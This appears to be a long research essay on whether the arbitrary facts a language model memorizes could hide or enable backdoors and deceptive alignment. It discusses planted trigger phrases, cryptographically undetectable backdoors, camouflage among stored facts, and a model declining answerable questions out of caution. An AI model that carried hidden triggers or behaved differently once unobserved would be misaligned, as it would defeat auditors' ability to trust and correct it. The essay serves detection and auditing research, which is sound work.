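# Memorized facts in language models as a place where hidden behavior could sit

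## The simplicity argument and the objection from stored facts

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers in those operations, and large models have billions of them or more. Engineers set the weights by gradient descent. They start with random values, run the network on real text, measure how badly it predicted, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, then repeat this many times. The common form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of text at each step.

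Loss measures how badly a model predicts, and it is convenient to count in bits. If a model gave the true next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits. This is one bit for a coin flip, about ten bits for a one-in-a-thousand guess, and almost zero for a confident correct answer. Suppose the text gives the year a small town was founded. A model that can only place the year somewhere in the last thousand years has a loss of about ten bits on it. A model that has the year stored in its weights has a loss close to zero, but no rule yields founding years, so the weights must hold roughly ten bits for that year. A model could store founding years this way for thousands of towns.

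The same model could store one more entry, a fixed response that it gives only when a certain odd phrase appears in the prompt. The phrase is a trigger, and the trigger together with the response is a backdoor. Usually somebody plants a backdoor on purpose. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, makes a comparison that gives a reason to worry about models nobody tampered with. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and badly on inputs with clues that training is over. From the outside, it behaves like a model with a backdoor, except that ordinary training produced the behavior.

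Description length is the number of bits in the shortest complete description of a thing, and it is always relative to a language. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the example of *Hamlet*. The full text describes the play, but so does a compressed file for a reader with the right software, and so do the words "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who has memorized it. Theorists usually fix the language by picking a general-purpose computer and measuring the length of the shortest program that produces the thing, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Switching to another computer changes this length by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one computer imitate the other. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, is unsure that the constant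 is always harmless. He often prefers a cruder measure, the number of weights a network uses to encode an algorithm.

### The argument

1. Among networks that fit the training data about equally well, training favors those with short descriptions.
2. Hidden or scrambled structure makes a network's description longer.
3. Such structure earns nothing on the training data, because it does not lower the loss.
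4. So ordinary training is unlikely to produce it.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives the sum behind this argument. For a model p on a dataset, the total is L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x), the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits of loss that remain on the data. Storing a founding year adds about ten bits to the description, and a few more to attach it to the right town, but it takes nearly ten bits off the loss each time the training text mentions the year. After two or three mentions, the saving exceeds the added length. The odd phrase never occurs in ordinary training text, so storing an entry for it lengthens the description without reducing the loss. The form of the entry makes no difference, since a year and a canned response are both arbitrary content attached to a key. The argument covers only ordinary training. If an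 attacker slips the phrase and its response into the training text, storing the pair can reduce the total just as storing a year does, and premise 3 is false.

People usually use the simplicity argument to rule out backdoors hidden by cryptography, which are far more elaborate than a phrase and a response. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, describes a model altered to check each input for a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and to change its output if it finds one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. For some simple kinds of network, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data.

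ARC considers it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce machinery this precise. It finds informal scrambling much more plausible, since people already fail to interpret most trained networks.

### What supports the first premise

Premise 1 began as an answer to the puzzle of why neural networks generalize. Classical learning theory measures a class of functions by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It guarantees good performance on new data only when that number is small compared with the training set. About ten years ago, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues got successful image classifiers to fit a standard image collection with random labels. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay on this history, describes the search that followed for an implicit preference that keeps networks from memorizing when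 a rule would work.

The cleanest evidence for a preference for simple functions comes from *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), which studied functions from seven binary inputs to one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ functions. The researchers drew a network's weights at random a hundred million times and recorded which function each draw produced. The probability of a function f fell exponentially with its complexity, roughly as 2 to the power −aK(f) + b, where K is a compression-based stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and a and b are constants. Widening the spread of the random weights weakened the preference. When the target was simple, networks with the weaker preference, trained on 64 of the inputs, did clearly worse on the other 64. A learner with no preference at all did no better than chance.

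In that result, the number of functions with complexity K grows about as fast as the probability of each one falls, so an untrained network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. Any particular complicated function is very improbable, but the chance of getting some complicated function is not small. Training data rule out most of the complicated functions, but they can't rule out one that differs from the simple function only on inputs that never appear in training. Mingard and colleagues did find that trained networks most often learned a function simpler than the target. Still, the simplicity argument seems to be stronger evidence against any particular hidden mechanism, such as a backdoor, than against there being one at all.

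SGD does not draw weights at random. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how well random draws that fit the training set would do on new images, and compared that with gradient descent. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600, so with more data the architecture's bias seems to account for more of the performance on new images. The networks had at most about 150,000 two-valued weights, so this is only weak evidence.

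Marty and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the case of stored facts. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits as above or below five, and each image also carried a watermark from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks helped prediction, but using them meant memorizing each arbitrary pattern, much as a model memorizes founding years. With little data the networks relied on the digit's shape, and they switched to the watermarks only once there was enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the added complexity. Across this experiment and a companion one with misleading colors, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with those at which it happened. However, Marty and colleagues estimated a model's description length from the extra loss it accumulated while learning, so "short" in their experiment means "quick to learn".

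The newest result is a theorem about the size of a network's weights, which training recipes usually push toward zero through weight decay. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that the smallest total weight size with which a network can compute a function f grows in step with K(f)/log₂ K(f), where K is now the true Kolmogorov complexity. Making the weights as small as possible then amounts to looking for the shortest program. The proof covers looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly, with weights of fixed precision. It concerns the network with the smallest weights that exists and does not address how training might find it. Drawing networks at random does not obviously help, because Musat shows that in very wide networks of this kind, random draws give either almost no networks with small weights or almost only networks that never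 output anything.

The evidence above comes from settings quite different from language models. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), it was long an open question whether language models share this preference for simplicity, and the first evidence came in 2024, when researchers found that transformers learn interactions among few elements before interactions among many. *Position* (2026), a call to study how models change during training, suggests that the bias may instead be toward patterns that are disproportionately frequent in the data, and that these patterns may happen to be simple. In that case, a model would favor a founding year that appears ten thousand times over a simple rule that appears twice.

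The simplicity preference also depends on the training method. Muon, a newer alternative to SGD, has spread quickly because it is fast, and DeepSeek-V4 is among the language models trained with it. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue that Muon's speed comes with the loss of this preference, because gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and adds others one at a time, while Muon learns them all at once. In one experiment, they trained a small network on a single four-item mapping with seven input formats and seven output formats, using only some of the format pairings. With SGD, the network learned the shared mapping and handled pairings it had not seen in training. With a simplified Muon, it fit the training data just as perfectly but did so by memorizing each pairing separately.

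A complicated network can also compute a simple function. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of the function, and a network's internals can be tangled without making that function more complex. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that output the same picture of a skull. The network found by an open-ended evolutionary search had tidy parts that it reused, while the one trained with SGD had redundant, tangled parts, which Kumar and colleagues liken to spaghetti code. If large models resemble the SGD network, premise 1 is better evidence against strange behavior than against strange internal structure.

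A function with a short program is not necessarily simple for a network. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) redesigned the nonlinear functions inside a small transformer to suit particular tasks, which cut the training needed for addition to between a third and a half. The standard design failed completely at copying sequences longer than those in its training set, even though copying takes only a very short program. The signature check in a cryptographic backdoor takes a few pages of ordinary code, so program length alone is a modest barrier to it. The better reason to doubt that a network would develop one is that standard transformers learn exact calculation badly. We also can't settle the matter simply by measuring lengths, since description length is universal in principle but difficult to quantify for real networks, according to *Quantifying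 and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026).

So premise 1 has decent support for what small networks compute, and for language models it is mostly extrapolation.

### Two forms of the objection

Even if training does favor simple networks, a language model still stores an enormous number of facts, such as founding years, that no short rule can replace, because storing them reduced its training loss. The network that training favors is therefore not small and clean enough for anything odd to stand out. The objection from stored facts starts from this point and has two forms that are easy to confuse.

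In the camouflage form of the objection, a hidden entry looks like the facts around it. An auditor who could list what the example model stores would find thousands of arbitrary associations between a name and a year, and one equally arbitrary association between a phrase and a response. Even if the planted pair takes its full number of bits to store, that number is tiny compared with the total for the rest. The pair is no more likely to arise as a result, so the four-step argument still holds as a claim about training. But it no longer works as a check on the finished model, because the network contains so much patternless content for innocent reasons that finding some is no sign of trouble.

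In the raw-material form, stored knowledge makes the hidden behavior shorter to describe. For example, the trigger might be "any town founded in 1871" instead of an odd phrase. Without stored founding years, the description would have to list the towns, but a model that already holds them needs only the year and a reference to the stored facts, perhaps ten bits plus the length of the reference. Marty and colleagues suggest that early training on broad data does the same for useful skills, making complex solutions shorter to describe before training on a specific task begins. Carlsmith argues similarly that a capable model will represent concepts such as honesty and reward in detail whatever its goals are, so the descriptions of different goals differ in length only by what it takes to point to one concept or another.

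The objection challenges premise 2, specifically how much length the mechanism adds to a network that already exists. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, a mechanism that adds a thousand bits is effectively ruled out. One that adds fifteen bits is about thirty thousand times less probable, but that is far from impossible when there are many such mechanisms to choose from.

The camouflage form requires stored content to have no pattern, while the raw-material form requires it to be organized well enough for other parts of the network to use. Founding years may well meet both requirements, since no rule generates them and yet they are easy to refer to. But an experiment that supports one form provides little evidence about the other.

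Whether networks store memorized content differently from general mechanisms, the computations that serve many different inputs, is a separate question that only experiments can answer. Early evidence suggests they might. In the format-pairing experiment, the network that found the shared mapping had a middle layer of approximate rank four, meaning that it used about four independent directions, one for each item. The memorizing network's layer used many more. If language models show a comparable difference, an auditor could separate the founding years from the mechanisms for grammar and arithmetic, and search the years for the phrase that does not belong. This would help most against camouflage. It would help less against a trigger like "any town founded in 1871", which might have no entry of its own among the years, only a small mechanism that reads them.

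## How many bits of fact a language model holds

The camouflage form of the objection works only if the model stores a large amount of content that no rule can replace. Estimating that amount requires deciding which facts to count, which is hard because most facts are neither fully arbitrary nor fully derivable.

### Which facts are incompressible

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) studies how many obscure facts language models can recall. It treats a fact as an entity, an attribute and a value, such as a town, its founding year and 1871. A fact is incompressible if nobody could derive, compute or infer its value from other known facts or from regularities in language.

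Li also uses the example of founding years, assuming a plausible range of 1500 to 2025. That leaves about 500 candidates, so specifying the year takes about 9 bits. Other knowledge can reduce this further. Almost all of those years are implausible for a town in Nebraska, for example, and choosing among a hundred remaining candidates takes under 7 bits.

A capital city takes fewer bits to store, because capitals tend to be large. Suppose a country has twenty well-known cities and the largest is the capital three times out of four (these numbers are invented but plausible). Without a rule, specifying the capital takes 4.3 bits. With the rule that the largest city is usually the capital, it takes less than half a bit for a country that fits and more than six for one that doesn't, such as Australia. The average is under two. A good rule therefore greatly reduces the bits needed for typical facts,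 but exceptions take more bits than they would without it.

Irregular plurals are exceptions of this kind. "Add an s" covers nearly all English nouns, but a model must store both that "child" breaks the rule and that its plural is "children". Some irregular plurals follow small patterns (foot and feet, tooth and teeth, goose and geese). By the definition, what these patterns don't explain is as incompressible as a founding year. Li nevertheless classifies word forms and vocabulary as language skill rather than fact, which causes a problem later.

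A multiplication result ought to cost nothing. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use the example of 2¹⁰⁰, whose 31 digits would take about a hundred bits to store as arbitrary digits. A model that can multiply needs none of them. A model that can't multiply has to store the answer or get it wrong, so the same fact can be incompressible for one network and free for another. (Whether a real network stores sums, computes them or gets by on rules of thumb is a question about its insides.)

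The number of bits a model needs to store a quoted passage depends on how predictable the wording is. A string of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 11 bits per token, or 704 bits. If a model can already guess each next token of ordinary prose with a probability of one in eight, a 64-token passage takes only 192 bits. A passage that repeats the word "cat" a thousand times takes almost none. Verbatim memorization, the ability to continue a training passage word for word, is therefore poor evidence of stored bits when measured on a single passage. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, found that the measure works better on groups of passages. Across many open models, the estimated entropy of a set of texts, roughly its unpredictability in bits, correlated linearly with the models' memorization scores on that set.

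All these bit counts assume a reader who has the general rules but not the training data. A reader who also had the training data could look the facts up, so describing them would take far fewer bits.

### Why training stores facts it has seen once

Neural networks routinely fit examples that appear only once in their training data, although the calculation in the previous section seems to leave out such facts. By that calculation, storing a founding year saves bits overall after two or three mentions, but uses slightly more bits than it saves after one. Image classifiers show how much networks can memorize from single examples. They commonly reach 95 to 100% accuracy on their training sets and 50 to 80% on new images, which means they have memorized many labels they could not have predicted.

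Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why memorization can be the right thing to do. He defines it by comparing the probability that a model trained on a set S gives an example in S its recorded label with the probability that a model trained on S without that example does. If the first probability is much higher, say by more than 0.5, the model has memorized the label.

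A training set of n questions about towns might be drawn from a long-tailed distribution, in which people ask about a few towns constantly and many towns rarely. Some towns will appear in the training set exactly once. Such a town might have a true frequency of about 1/n, in which case it will probably come up again, and storing its answer reduces the error on new questions by about 1/n. Or it might be so rare that it will practically never come up again, and storing its answer is useless. A learner can't tell from a single appearance which kind of town it is, so to get the useful answers it must memorize the answers for all the towns that appear once. In a long-tailed distribution, enough of these answers are useful to make this worthwhile.

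Feldman turns this into a bound on any learning algorithm A:

error(A) ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples that A gets wrong)

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen item. An item with frequency α turns up exactly once in n draws with a probability proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The ratio is therefore the average frequency of items that turned up once, and this is also the rate at which the learner will meet such an item again and get it wrong.

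Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 items and n = 50,000 samples under Zipf's law, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each example that appears only once and that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error. About 17% of the samples appear only once, so a learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. This is a large increase, since the best achievable error in this setting is about 15% with ten equally common answers.

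Feldman's argument requires labels that can't be predicted from the rest of the data, and incompressible facts meet that condition by definition. For photographs, Feldman must also assume that learning the label of one unusual bird picture helps with similar pictures. That assumption is unnecessary for founding years because the same town comes up again, so the argument fits facts rather better than the images that prompted it. Even if a town's year appears only once and is wrong, storing it is still the best policy, as long as the recorded year is more likely to be right than any other. A well-trained model should therefore store many useless entries and many false ones.

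There is decent evidence for this in image classification. Training methods with a strong formal privacy guarantee can't memorize individual labels, and Feldman cites a case where such a method reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training of the same model. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang then tested the theory directly in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), and found memorized training images that significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to check the theory on language tasks. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, counts those results as support but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025)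 suggests that a model can also combine rare things it has memorized to handle cases it has never seen. If so, that somewhat supports the raw-material form of the objection.

Feldman's ideal learner has unlimited storage, but language models don't. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters (another word for weights) trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Its parameters take up about 32 gigabytes. Such a model can't keep everything that appears once in its training text, and how much it can keep depends on how many bits each parameter can store.

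### Bits per parameter

Heinzerling and Inui (2020) made an early attempt to find the limit by counting facts. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, they trained networks on sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database. A network with 125 million parameters memorized a million of these facts with 95% accuracy, or five million with 79%, and capacity grew roughly linearly with size. But a count of facts doesn't give the number of bits, because some facts, such as a passport number, take many more bits than others, such as a person's sex.

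In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) calculated exactly how many bits a model needs to store facts about invented people. (This is Yuanzhi Li, not Bojie Li, who wrote *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.) They drew each person's attributes independently at random, except for work city, which was set by the employer's headquarters and so added no bits. A birth date, drawn from 67,200 possibilities, takes 16 bits. Birth city, university, major and employer take between 6.6 and 8.2 bits each, and the choice of pronoun takes one, for a total of 47.6 bits per person. The model must also learn which of 160 million possible names belong to somebody, which adds about 7 bits per person when there are a million people.

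Facts about real people would take fewer bits to store, because a person's birth city helps predict their university, and their university helps predict their employer. The attributes here are drawn at random to remove these regularities.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained language models on short biographies of these people, in varied wording, until each fact had appeared 1,000 times. They used a counting argument to turn a model's loss into a lower bound on the bits it had stored. If there are N facts, each with T equally likely values, and the trained model still has a loss of ℓ bits on each, its weights must hold at least N × (log₂ T − ℓ) bits, because a network with fewer possible settings could not reach that loss on every possible set of facts. For example, if training cuts the loss on a thousand founding years from 9 bits to 1, the weights hold at least 8,000 bits about them.

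Networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters had a peak capacity of 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter, and architecture made little difference. A network could learn its dataset almost perfectly as long as the dataset needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Rounding the finished weights from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced the capacity, while rounding them to 4 cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. After some training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use the facts they had stored to answer such questions about the other half.

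At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. That would be enough to store the founding years of about 1.5 billion towns at 9 bits each, not counting the towns' names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that it exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, which together contain about 20.5 billion words.

No real training run comes close to these conditions. When the models saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about one bit per parameter. In another experiment, seven eighths of the training text described a huge number of other people, each of whom rarely appeared. This reduced capacity for the useful facts, at 100 exposures, by a factor of 20. Marking the useful biographies with a special token at the start limited the drop to a factor of two, so the web address at the top of a Wikipedia page may help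 a model in the same way.

Morris and colleagues trained small networks, from 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings of 64 tokens. Each string contains 704 bits of information, and learning one doesn't help a network predict another. The amount a network has memorized about a string is therefore 704 bits minus its loss on that string. As they enlarged the dataset, the total memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

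Quantization, the rounding of weights, does not seem to explain why Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter while Morris and colleagues found 3.6. Morris and colleagues describe the lower figure as an estimate made through quantization, but Allen-Zhu and Li measured it in unrounded networks and tried rounding afterwards. The English grammar in their biographies does not seem to explain the gap either, because they report the same 2 bits for people whose attributes were random codes in one fixed sentence pattern.

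The amount of training looks like a better explanation for the gap between the two figures. Morris and colleagues ran a million training steps with 2,048 strings in each. About 40,000 strings fill a network of 8 million parameters, so that network would have been trained on each string about 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for a biographical fact. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity doubled between 100 exposures and 1,000. They doubt that more training would add much, but their main runs stopped at 1,000. The two figures differ by less than a factor of two, while junk in the training data made a difference of a factor of twenty.

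### Testing real models

Li's study, which first appeared in April 2026, uses real-world facts and models that companies have released. Li tests the models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each tier. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, and nearly all of those are easy because a model can't reliably write questions that go beyond what it has stored. Another 557 come from Wikidata, and the largest group of these is about founding years. A further 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one real piece of that person's work. Li added the remaining 97 to balance the easier tiers, and removed questions that a rule could answer, such as arithmetic on years.

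Six reference models of increasing strength set the tiers, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs in tier three if the third model gets it right and the second gets it wrong. Tier seven holds the questions that all six got wrong. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker model had answered correctly where a stronger one failed, which usually means the question is ambiguous. A model's score is its accuracy averaged across the tiers.

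Li then compared scores with sizes for 93 models whose parameter counts are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. Scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size, by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). For the mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights on each token, total size predicted the score better than the size of the active fraction (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), so facts seem to be stored across all the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li had found much the same with their invented people.

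The most important result here is that the factual knowledge of open models of a given size has not measurably increased over time. On benchmarks of reasoning and similar skills, small models have been quickly catching up with older large ones. Researchers call this trend the "Densing Law", under which ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Li tested factual knowledge in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and well below the 1.29 points expected under the Densing Law.

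Li's data still leave room for a modest improvement in how many facts fit into a parameter. The upper end of the confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or about 11 points over almost three years. On Li's own line, a model would have to grow about fivefold to gain as much. The best estimate corresponds to a model a little under twice as large. Over the same period, the Densing Law corresponds to a model more than 600 times as large, so the data rule out anything like the progress in reasoning.

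Soon after the first version of Li's paper appeared, two readers reproduced the work and published *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, which inflated the scores of small models that guess a lot. They also flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of the top closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The finding about time held in every test they tried, including using separate baselines for each company and removing the reference models.

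Li replied that an AI agent had generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days, without any review, and agreed that the size estimates were too sensitive to the scoring. The revised version stops penalizing wrong answers, drops 89 flawed questions and reports ranges. The 90% interval extends about threefold in either direction, so the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The paper is still the work of one author, whose program uses another model to check the answers. I would trust the slope and the flat trend, since other people tried to refute the trend and failed, but not the size estimate for any single model.

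Scores can also understate what a model has stored, because a model may decline to answer questions it could get right. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. On the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%, so most of the drop is probably due to caution.

Whether a model stores a fact depends less on how famous the subject is than on how often text states that fact. On these questions about well-known entities, models on average gave the right name 73% of the time and the right year 47% of the time, since a famous bridge appears in thousands of documents and few of them mention when it opened. Relative to the prominence of the subject, models did worst on the founding years of places. Li's explanation is that a town's founding date usually appears in one paragraph of its history,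 while everything else written about the town concerns weather, sport and transit. So the founding years of small towns are a clean example of an incompressible fact, but they are among the facts a real model is least likely to have.

### Capacity and the share that facts take up

Two bits per parameter is an upper limit on the facts a network can store when it has nothing else to learn. A real model also has to store grammar, reasoning and much else, and we can't tell from the limit how its weights are divided among them.

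Li writes the division as N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling, for facts, procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and language. Li assumes this division to organize the argument and measures none of the three terms. The boundaries are also doubtful, because irregular plurals and word meanings count as language here, even though they are arbitrary and can't be derived from a rule. Even a good measurement of N_fact would therefore miss some of the arbitrary content a model stores.

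The flat trend over time doesn't determine the shares either. Suppose procedures and language took up half of a typical model's weights in 2023 and almost none in 2026, with facts filling the freed space. The room for facts would then have doubled. If the score depends on that room as it does on total size, it would have risen by about 4.5 points over the period, or 0.14 a month, almost exactly Li's best estimate. If the shares had stayed the same, the trend would be zero, which also fits the data.

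Morris and colleagues come closer to measuring how many bits of fact a model holds by using real web text instead of random strings. Once the training text held more information than a network could store, adding more text made the network retain less about each passage. With enough text, it completed passages from its training set no better than passages it had never seen. But their measure of memorization leaves out whatever a reference model, trained on much more text, can also predict. A founding year that appears in a hundred documents counts as generalization, because the reference model can predict it too. Their result covers single passages, so it leaves open how much of what large models hold is widely repeated facts rather than general patterns.

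There are other hints that real models store facts much less efficiently than two bits per parameter. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata. Wikidata holds billions of facts, so this is hundreds of parameters per fact, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's figure would suggest about ten.

For camouflage, however, the amount of stored fact matters more than its share. If a model with 7 billion parameters held only a twentieth of a bit per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li's networks did with junk in their training text, it would still hold 350 million bits, or nearly 40 million founding years at 9 bits each. A trigger phrase and a canned response that took 200 bits to store would be less than a millionth of that total.

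## Which description length the simplicity argument depends on

Premise 2 of the simplicity argument is about the description length that hidden structure adds, which can be a billion times smaller than the length of the whole network. The comparison between a 200-bit trigger and 350 million bits of stored fact is about the whole network's length.

### Total length, length given the training data, and marginal cost

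A network's total description length is the number of bits needed to describe all of it to a reader who has only the fixed language. The size of the file overstates this length, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) therefore defines a function's length as that of the shortest hypothesis that yields it, even if a particular set of weights takes more bits to describe. Urdshals (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connects the length to how much the weights can change without hurting the predictions. The more they can change, the less precisely they need to be written down.

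Nobody can compute the shortest description exactly, so researchers estimate it with a scheme usually explained using two people, Alice and Bob. Both start with the same untrained network and training recipe. Alice sends Bob the training text one token at a time, compressed with the network's current predictions, so each token takes as many bits as the network's loss on it. After each token, both train their copies on it. Bob ends up with the text and the same trained network as Alice, without her sending any weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) subtracts the bits the finished network would need for the same text and counts the remainder as the network's description length.

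This remainder can exceed the information in a fact. Suppose the network has a loss of 9 bits the first time it sees a town's founding year, 5 bits the second time, 2 bits the third time and almost nothing afterwards. The scheme uses 16 bits to encode a 9-bit year because the network learned it slowly. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved that on average the remainder is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. Their proof needs a condition that fails when a network memorizes so strongly that the training labels can almost be determined from its weights. A language model doesn't memorize most of its training text, but the incompressible facts it does memorize are close to that case.

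Now suppose Bob already has the whole training text and the recipe, including the random seed. He can rerun the training and get the same weights, so Alice needs to send nothing. If nobody recorded the random choices made during training, she has to send only those. By this measure, anything the training run produced adds no bits, whether it is a founding year or a strange trigger that arose unexpectedly. Only changes that someone made to the weights afterwards add bits.

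A reader who has the training text but can't rerun the training can look up the founding years, but not a trigger phrase that never occurs in the text. Describing that phrase still takes its full length, so the training data could be valuable to an auditor.

Marginal cost is the length of an addition for a reader who already has the network. A theorem of Kolmogorov complexity justifies treating it as a separate quantity:

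K(network and addition) = K(network) + K(addition | network)

*Algorithmic information theory* (2008), a survey chapter, credits the proof to Gács (1974). The equation holds up to a constant number of bits, provided that the reader has the network in its shortest form. Apart from the constant, having the network can shorten the description of an addition but never lengthen it. An odd phrase and a canned response unrelated to the stored facts take as many bits to describe as they would alone, while a goal that the network can express as a short pointer to something it already represents takes far fewer. The constant makes little difference to an addition of a thousand bits, but it could be larger than an addition of fifteen.

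Alice and Bob can estimate marginal description length by starting from a trained model instead of an untrained one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses this to tell whether further training teaches a model something new or brings out an ability it already had. Bringing out an ability may take very few bits, because if earlier training has narrowed the possible rules to a short list, one example can be enough to identify the right one. However, the paper's measure compares the model with its own predictions on new data, so it is about zero when the labels are random, even if the model memorizes every one. It therefore can't count arbitrary content that doesn't help on new examples, and most hidden triggers would be content of this kind.

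### The regular part and the arbitrary remainder

The sum of a model's length and its remaining loss is the length of a two-part code, which describes data by giving a model and then the information the model leaves out. In 1974, Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a very general version. It describes a string x by giving a finite set S that contains x, and then the position of x in that set. The set takes K(S) bits and the position takes log₂|S| bits.

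*Algorithmic information theory* illustrates this with a string that has a zero in every odd position and random bits elsewhere. If the string is 1,000 bits long, the set of all strings of that length with zeros in the odd positions takes only a few bits to describe, and specifying which member of the set it is takes another 500. The set containing only this string also gives a total of about 500 bits, but all of them go into describing the set. Kolmogorov's theory isolates the regular part by taking the shortest set description among those that reach the minimum total. Here that description is the rule about zeros, and the 500 random bits are the arbitrary remainder.

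Kolmogorov's structure function shows how the split changes as the model gets longer:

h(α) = the smallest log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

The function h(α) gives the size of the smallest remainder that a model of at most α bits can leave. As α grows the remainder shrinks, but the total α + h(α) can't fall below K(x), up to a constant. Once the total reaches that floor, the model has captured all of the regularity, and each bit added to the model only moves one bit of noise into it from the remainder.

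Almost all the information in a table of 1,000 founding years, each drawn from 512 possible years, is in the remainder, because "all tables of 1,000 years in this range" is a short description and choosing one such table takes 9,000 bits. This is still true if x is a text that mentions each year 50 times, because the set of texts in which every town keeps the same year throughout is also short to describe, and the position in that set contains the same 9,000 bits about years.

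A language model can't use a set like that. Its weights stay fixed while it reads, and the mentions of a town are usually in separate documents, so it must predict each mention separately. The 50,000 mentions take 450,000 bits if the weights don't contain the years, while putting the years in the weights takes 9,000. So when the models in a two-part code must be language models, the shortest code puts repeated facts in the model, even though they are no more regular than before.

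Restrictions of this kind seem necessary for the split to mean much. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) proves that a string has a flat structure function unless it shares information with the halting sequence, the uncomputable list of which programs eventually stop. That exception should not apply to ordinary text, and the paper concludes that two-part codes need limits on the models they allow. Even in the textbook example, the split is drawn in different places. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, divide a record of planetary observations into meaningful laws of gravity and accidental observational parameters. The 2008 chapter uses the same example but counts the parameters as meaningful, leaving only the measurement errors as accidental. Founding years are much like those parameters, since no law yields them but a good description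 of the data uses them repeatedly.

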